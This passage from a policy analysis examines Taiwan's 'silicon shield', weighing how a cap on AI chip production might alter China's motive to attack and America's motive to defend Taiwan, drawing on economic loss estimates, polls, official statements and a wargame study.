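A cap that bound both the United States and China might make Taiwan safer. If Washington could not use Taiwanese chips to pull further ahead, Beijing would have less to gain by cutting them off. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not discuss a cap, but this follows from their argument if Beijing trusts the limit and does not see it as a way to keep China behind.

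A limit on chip output alone might not satisfy Beijing. Pham and Scholten cite estimates that the United States has 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 15 percent, a ratio of nearly five to one. An agreement that shared out new chips in the same proportion would preserve that ratio, however low the cap was. The training limits in the draft agreement of November 2025 would address Beijing's fear more directly, because they set the same ceiling for each country.

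A cap could reduce the motive to attack while it lasted, but that motive could return suddenly if the agreement broke down. The country with access to working fabs in Taiwan could then expand fastest, and both governments would know it. If China expected the United States to leave the agreement, it might want to disable or seize the fabs first.

### Peacetime limits and the shock of war

McKinney thinks American export controls have weakened deterrence. A threat to cut off China's chips in a war works only if China is still getting them. When governments withhold chips in peacetime, Chinese companies look for substitutes, so losing the rest in a war would be less of a shock. He adds that if the search for substitutes fails, China has more reason to seize Taiwan's industry. On his account, the controls raise the danger whether China's own chipmakers succeed or fail, which makes his theory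 hard to test. Both effects could be real, but for different products, since China can replace ordinary chips much more easily than the most advanced ones.

*Deterrence Gap* lists the chip controls and the move of production to the United States among four changes that make an invasion more likely. It calls an invasion within ten years "likely" and puts the probability near the top of a 51 to 80 percent range. Only 10 percent of experts in a survey it cites thought an invasion probable in that time, though 63 percent thought it possible.

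Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model of trade and war. Two rival leaders try to settle a dispute, and each knows privately how much a war would harm their own country. Each announces a figure for that harm, and the one with the higher figure has to make a concession. Both therefore have reason to understate the harm, and if both understate it too much, the talks fail and war follows. The more trade the two countries would lose in a war, the more room there is for agreement. A country that cuts its trade with a rival can make smaller concessions but raises the risk of war.

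Mayer and colleagues applied the model to the United States and China. When they ignored the risk of war, the best American tariff on Chinese goods was 13 percent, because a large buyer can push down the prices it pays. When they included the risk, the best tariff fell to 8 percent. This result depends on their assumption about how likely the two countries are to settle a dispute peacefully. The 13 percent tariff became best again only when that chance fell below 60 percent. The model covers trade in general and treats other countries as neutral, so it gives no estimate for Taiwan or chips.

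*Microchips and sneakers*, however, uses network analysis to measure the security side-effects of trade and finds that trade's pacifying effect can weaken as the weaker state gets better at exploiting what it gains. If China turned Taiwanese chips into better weapons, the other costs of a war would fall. Pham and Scholten agree with McKinney that broad controls erode deterrence over time, but they accept that someone who thinks a war is likely soon might prefer the technological lead.

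An output cap is also a peacetime limit, so it might have a similar effect. In the table, which uses invented numbers, China starts with 100 units of chips a year, 60 from Taiwan and 40 from its own fabs, and a war stops the Taiwanese supply. Where China is free to expand its own production, it replaces half of any supply it loses in peacetime.

| Peacetime limit | From Taiwan | From Chinese fabs | Left during a war | Loss caused by the war |
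|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Export controls remove 40 Taiwanese units | 20 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Cap cuts all producers by 40%, and China restarts idle fabs in the war | 36 | 24 | 40 | 20 |
| Cap cuts all producers by 40%, and idle fabs no longer exist | 36 | 24 | 24 | 36 |
| Cap cuts Taiwan by 40% but leaves China free | 36 | 52 | 52 | 36 |

In every case China has less to lose than it would without limits. But unlike export controls, a cap that applies to Chinese fabs stops China from building substitutes. If China's idle fabs have been dismantled, it would still lose 60 percent of its chips in a war, the same share as with no limit. If they are ready to restart, it would lose a third. Taiwan would therefore have reason to want spare Chinese capacity dismantled, but it could hardly ask for that without facing the same demand.

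These figures do not distinguish AI chips from other chips, so they overstate the effect of a cap on AI chips. Under the present export controls, China still stands to lose mainly ordinary chips, which such a cap would not affect. The cap would therefore lower L only a little, but it might lower D a good deal if it restrained American AI. So on the Chinese half of the silicon shield, Taiwan would probably gain more than it lost from a cap that Beijing expected to last.

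Copeland's theory suggests that the terms of access to chips would matter more to Beijing than the number of chips. A small allowance that China could count on for twenty years might give it a better reason to leave Taiwan alone than large purchases that Washington could stop at any time. The administration lifted restrictions on chip design software in July 2025, eased the rules for the H200 in January 2026 and imposed surcharges on chip sales to China, so Chinese planners have had little reason to expect any set of terms to last.

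## Whether chipmaking secures American support

David Sacks explains in *Trump's Trade Policy Feeds Taiwan's Growing U.S. Skepticism* that the silicon shield argument, as it applies to the United States, depends on the fear that losing Taiwan's chips would cause a global depression. That fear would bring in American forces only if the loss were very large and fighting looked like a good way to avoid it. The evidence that the loss would be large is much better than the evidence that a war would prevent it.

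### What losing the chips would cost

Bloomberg Economics (2026) published the most detailed estimate in February, updating its widely quoted 2024 figure of $10 trillion. That month, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* (Mickle, 2026) revealed a confidential study that the consulting firm McKinsey wrote in 2022 for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group. Reuters reported a "general estimate" that Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, gave the Senate in 2023. The other figures in the table come from *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022), a paper for Defense Priorities, a Washington research group that favours fewer military commitments.

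| Estimate | Assumed event | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2016 | A severe US-China war lasting a year | US output falls 5–10%, China's 25–35% |
| Boston Consulting Group and the chip association, 2021 | Taiwan's foundries stop for a year | Electronics makers lose $490 billion in revenue |
| McKinsey, 2022 | The supply of chips from Taiwan stops | US output falls 11% ($2.5 trillion), China's 16% ($2.8 trillion) |
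| Reported by Nikkei Asia, 2022 | The US does not fight but imposes sanctions on China like those on Russia | The world loses over $2.6 trillion |
| Haines, 2023 | An invasion stops TSMC's production | The world loses $600 billion to $1 trillion a year for the first few years |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | A year-long blockade, with 50% tariffs between the US and China | World output falls 5.3%, US output 3.2%, China's 8.9% |
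| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | A year-long US-China war that ends all trade between them | World output falls 9.6% ($10.6 trillion), US output 6.6%, China's 11% |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, such as revenue and output. But McKinsey and Bloomberg both estimated American output without Taiwanese chips, and McKinsey's estimated loss is more than three times Bloomberg's figure for a blockade. They probably disagree about how much other production stops when chips run out. Bloomberg assumes that production falls in proportion to chip supply, so a carmaker that loses 30 percent of its chips makes 30 percent fewer cars. Stockpiles could make the real loss smaller, but it could also be larger because one missing chip can hold up a whole car. Bloomberg calculates that a war would reduce world output by more than 15 percent if every industry that needs chips shut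 down.

The chip shortage during the pandemic is the closest thing to a real test. Brian Deese, then director of Joe Biden's National Economic Council, said the shortage took a percentage point off the American economy in 2021, according to Fortune (2022). Taiwan's fabs were running at the time, so a complete halt in their production would presumably do far more damage.

The trade group that commissioned McKinsey's study wanted subsidies for American fabs, which is a reason to be wary of the study's high figure. But the group kept the study private, so the figure was probably not meant for lobbying. Bloomberg's figures for the United States may be too low, since they leave out a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals and probably understate how far AI stocks would fall. The estimates are very uncertain, but even a 3.2 percent fall in economic output would be a bad recession.

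### Officials who name chips as a reason

Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said in 2022 that losing Taiwan's chips would cause "a deep and immediate recession". Two years later she told a House hearing that a Chinese takeover of TSMC would be "absolutely devastating", because the United States bought 92 percent of its leading-edge chips from the company in Taiwan, Asia Financial reported. Scott Bessent, Donald Trump's treasury secretary, said in January 2026 that a blockade or the destruction of Taiwan's capacity would be "an economic apocalypse".

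These officials worried about American dependence on Taiwan, and their governments responded mainly by trying to reduce it. Raimondo was promoting about $52 billion in support for the American chip industry when she warned of a recession. Bessent's colleagues were threatening tariffs to bring production home. Their statements show that Washington takes the danger seriously, but they are weak evidence that it would go to war over chips.

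According to the passage that DefenseScoop quotes from the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), Taiwan gets attention "partly because of Taiwan's dominance of semiconductor production" but mostly because of its location. The island gives access to the Second Island Chain, a line of Pacific islands that includes Guam, and separates Northeast Asia from Southeast Asia. The strategy also calls deterring a conflict over Taiwan "a priority", as the Jamestown Foundation notes.

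Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, told senators that Taiwan matters for two reasons: an invasion or blockade would cause an economic shock, and allies would stop trusting American support and move closer to China if the United States abandoned the island. Allies could lose that trust even if Taiwan made no chips.

AI may be strengthening the economic reason for the United States to support Taiwan. *All-In on AI*, from the Stimson Center, argues that the AI race is moving too fast for Arizona's plants to supply much of what the United States needs, so American companies must keep relying on Taiwan. But Washington could care a great deal about Taiwan's safety and still decide that a war would be worse than losing the chips.

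American voters respond to the argument about chips. The Reagan Institute, which promotes a strong American military, asked in 2025 which reasons made people more likely to support military action to defend Taiwan. Taiwan News reported that chip production led with 71 percent, but the security of other allies and the danger of looking unreliable each drew 70 percent. Hearing the reasons raised support by six points among Democrats and ten among Republicans, to around 80 percent in both parties.

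Americans are much less willing to help Taiwan when that means sending troops. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait* found that 63 percent of Americans would support sending Taiwan more arms and supplies if China invaded, but only 43 percent would support sending US troops.

### Why an expensive loss may not justify a war

McCallion accepts that losing Taiwan's chips would be very damaging, but argues that a war with China would be much worse, so it makes no sense to fight one for the sake of chips. He calls the chip question "largely irrelevant" to whether the United States should defend Taiwan, and thinks Washington should calm relations with Beijing while it builds up other sources of supply.

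The obvious reply is that people who want to defend Taiwan hope to prevent an attack, in which case the United States would avoid both losses. Whether a promise to fight is worthwhile then depends on how much it lowers the chance of an attack. Let L be what the United States loses if China attacks and it stays out, and W what it loses if it fights. If the promise lowers the chance of an attack from q to r, it reduces the expected loss when

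r × W < q × L

Bloomberg's first-year figures can illustrate this if its blockade estimate (3.2 percent of output) stands in for L and its war estimate (6.6 percent) for W. The promise would then have to cut the chance of an attack by a little more than half, for example from 20 percent to below 9.7 percent. These figures leave out deaths and the risk of nuclear war. If including them made fighting ten times as harmful as staying out, the promise would have to cut the chance of an attack by 90 percent.

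McCallion doubts that a firmer American position would lower the chance of a Chinese attack at all. He argues that Beijing cares far more about Taiwan than Washington does, and that an American military build-up might persuade China to attack before its prospects got worse. People who disagree usually think a firmer position would make Beijing more cautious, and we can't tell which view is right from the size of the chip loss.

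The promise also has to be believable. If W is larger than L, the United States would lose less by staying out once China has attacked, and Beijing can work this out too. Chips alone therefore do little to make the promise believable. Doshi's point about allies is a stronger reason to believe it, because breaking the promise would damage American alliances everywhere.

American commitments to Taiwan are also older than its chip industry. The United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1954, 33 years before TSMC opened. Mickle writes that for decades the commitment rested on geopolitics, respect for democracy and the wish to contain China. Sacks wants American officials to say plainly that their interest in Taiwan neither began with chips nor depends on how many the United States imports. But the older reasons did not stop Washington from ending the treaty when it wanted better relations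 with Beijing.

Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, raises a different objection from McCallion's, though both are associated with Defense Priorities. Goldstein, one of the strongest opponents of fighting for chips, fears that the silicon shield might persuade the United States to do so. He welcomes TSMC's fabs in Arizona, but says the investment may come to look like "a large bribe" that gives America a stake in Taiwan and helps drag it into a war. He thinks protecting TSMC's plants in Taiwan can't justify such a war.

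### Whether a war would save the fabs

American forces could not maintain the supply of chips during an invasion. Mickle reports that most of Taiwan's chipmaking is around Hsinchu, next to the beaches best suited to a landing. Bloomberg notes that many military targets in Taiwan are close to economic centres, so even precise strikes might damage fabs. Power cuts, severed cables and frightened engineers could stop production even in fabs that were not hit. McCallion cites a US congressional commission's finding that an uncontrolled shutdown damages chipmaking equipment, which can take months or years to repair or replace.

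American intervention might also increase the damage to chip factories. Bloomberg expects Taiwan's defences to collapse quickly without help. American help would probably prolong the war, which would mean more strikes and a longer blockade. A quick Chinese victory might therefore preserve the factory buildings better than a successful defence would.

Chips could still give the United States a reason to fight. If it won the war, American companies could help Taiwan's engineers rebuild the industry, and China would not control what was left. The 2021 study estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion, so keeping even a damaged industry would be worth a lot. But a president who fought for this reason would be fighting for chips that would arrive several years later, after the recession had begun.

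A blockade gives Washington a better chance of saving the fabs, because they might survive it undamaged. Bloomberg expects world chip inventories to run out within weeks of a blockade, and thinks exports could take months to restart if the fabs had stood idle. Breaking the blockade early could therefore prevent much of the loss, but it could also start a war that destroys the fabs.

### What President Trump has said

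Trump often talks about Taiwan's chips, mostly as something America should get back. During the 2024 campaign, he suggested that Taiwan should "pay insurance" for its defence. Early in his second term, according to Mickle, he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Xi Jinping breathed heavily whenever the two presidents discussed Taiwan. Trump disliked this and urged Huang to make chips in the United States.

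Trump said much more in an interview in Beijing after meeting Xi in May 2026, transcribed in Senate Democrats' *Bret Baier Interviews Donald Trump in Beijing for Fox News* (2026). He said he did not want Taiwan to declare independence and then expect Americans to "travel 9,500 miles to fight a war". He was holding back about $12 billion of weapons for Taiwan, which he called "a very good negotiating chip". He repeated that Taiwan "stole our chip industry", and said he would like everyone making chips there to move to America because Taiwan was in "a heated situation". He expected the United States to have 40 to 50 percent of the world's chip business by the end of his term.

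In the discussion of Taiwan, he never gave chips as a reason to defend it. He treated the danger to the island as a reason for its chipmakers to leave. But he did not rule out fighting. He said that if Taiwan went independent, China would probably do something harsh and would "be met harshly". He also said that American policy had not changed, and that China would not act while he was in office but might afterwards.

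Before the trip, members of Trump's administration had dismissed warnings that he might use Taiwan as a bargaining chip, according to Brookings. Mistreanu (2026) reported that the interview made people in Taiwan more anxious. Trump's words are hard to weigh because he often bargains in public and strategic ambiguity requires a president to be vague. The delayed weapons are better evidence, because they show he was willing to make Taiwan's defence depend on his dealings with China, even though American companies needed Taiwan's chips.

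Xi visited the White House in September. Chew (2026), in *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan*, noted that the two leaders had not discussed the island in detail, and argued that it still had economic and military value for Washington. The next day a senior Taiwanese diplomat said that arming Taiwan so that it could protect its freedom and supply the world with semiconductors was in America's national interest (AsiaOne, *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). Taipei was using the shield argument to ask for weapons, a much smaller request than American troops. David Perdue, the US ambassador to China, said that Taiwan policy had not changed (The Jerusalem Post, *Taipei official*).

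The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) cites a report by China's state news agency that Trump told Xi the United States does not support Taiwan independence. American officials have used similar words for decades, but Beijing would prefer them to say they oppose independence.

### Plants in America

Trump's interview partly supports the fear in Taiwan that Washington will stop caring about the island once the United States can make its own chips. Sacks cites a 2025 poll in which 60 percent of Taiwanese respondents did not consider the United States trustworthy, up ten points from 2024. A Stimson Center commentary criticises prominent Americans who say openly that Taiwan's fate will not matter once enough production has moved. It argues that such talk helps politicians who are sceptical of the United States or close to Beijing.

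One reply is that the American plants are too small to replace Taiwan soon. Sacks cites a forecast that the American share of world chipmaking capacity will rise only from about 10 percent to 14 percent by 2032, and Mickle cites one that the share will be 10 percent in 2030. These figures cover all chips, and TSMC has since enlarged its Arizona plans, so the American share of advanced chips could be much higher. Raimondo aimed for a fifth of the world's advanced chips by 2030. Even Trump's figure of 40 to 50 percent would leave at least half of the business elsewhere.

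Growing demand could also keep the United States dependent on Taiwan. Suppose American customers need 40 advanced chips and get them all from Taiwan. If demand doubles to 80 and American fabs supply 40 percent of it, or 32 chips, customers would still need 48 from Taiwan, 8 more than before.

But the first American plants might reduce the motive to defend Taiwan more than those numbers suggest. In an emergency, Washington could reserve the 32 domestic chips for the armed forces, hospitals and power companies. The United States would still suffer a recession without the other 48, but it would no longer face the most frightening shortages. A president who might have fought to keep the military supplied could decide that keeping phones cheap didn't justify a war.

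The argument that shared production binds the two countries depends on the American plants needing Taiwan, and at present they would struggle without it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Phoenix fabs depend on about 2,000 Taiwanese engineers and staff, and that training enough Americans will take years. TSMC also develops its new processes in Taiwan, so an American fab cut off from the island might run for a while but would soon fall behind. The bond will weaken if American engineers take over the work and research moves to the United States too. According to Stimson's commentary, the United States would need decades to develop a comparable industry.

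The Arizona plants probably do little to weaken American resolve to defend Taiwan in the next few years, but they could weaken it more in the 2030s, especially if they can operate without Taiwanese help. Their effect depends less on the number of fabs than on how long those fabs could keep running after Taiwan fell.

### A wargame about the shield

Keenan Harris's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Taiwanese Silicon Shield*, used a wargame to study how the location of chip production affects conflict between nuclear powers. Keenan Harris is not the Harris who wrote *Broken Nest* with McKinney. The game, "SIGNAL: Silicon Shield", adds the semiconductor supply chain to SIGNAL, an earlier game about nuclear escalation. Lakkaraju and Reddie explain that in each round of SIGNAL, players first negotiate or make threats, then make their moves, and finally work out the results. They can use conventional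 forces, cyberattacks and several kinds of nuclear weapon.

In Harris's preliminary results, the shield delayed the failure of deterrence but made failure more likely in later rounds. Concentrated chip production raised the stakes, and Harris suggests that countries may feel compelled to use force to secure the supply or deny it to a rival. Dependence on Taiwan's chips could then bring American forces into a war, as believers in the shield expect, but could also help cause that war.

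The result is only suggestive. Players risk nothing real, and knowing that a game will end may make them more reckless in the last rounds. The result would be more persuasive if the same rise did not appear in games where many countries made chips.

### What a cap would change

If chips do little to secure American support, Taiwan would lose little protection by making fewer of them. Its location would be the same, and allies would still be watching whether Washington kept its promises. The danger would come from negotiating the limits, because a president who wanted China to sign a cap might offer to delay arms sales to Taiwan in return. Trump said in May that he and Xi had discussed possible guardrails on AI. They discussed Taiwan at the same summit, while Trump was holding back weapons for the island. Taiwan could also lose some goodwill, because TSMC would have less reason to announce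 the large American investments that Trump likes.

If American dependence on Taiwan's chips helps protect Taiwan, a cap on AI chips would leave most of that dependence in place, since makers of phones, computers and cars would need Taiwan as much as before. The cap would mainly reduce the harm a war could do to AI investment and the stock prices that depend on it, and it might cause some of that harm itself by slowing the AI business in peacetime.

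If Washington signed a cap on AI chip output, it would already want fewer AI chips, so its AI-related motive for supporting Taiwan would probably have weakened before it asked Taipei to agree. A Taiwanese refusal would not restore that motive, but Taipei could still protect Washington's other motives by keeping ordinary chip production at home.
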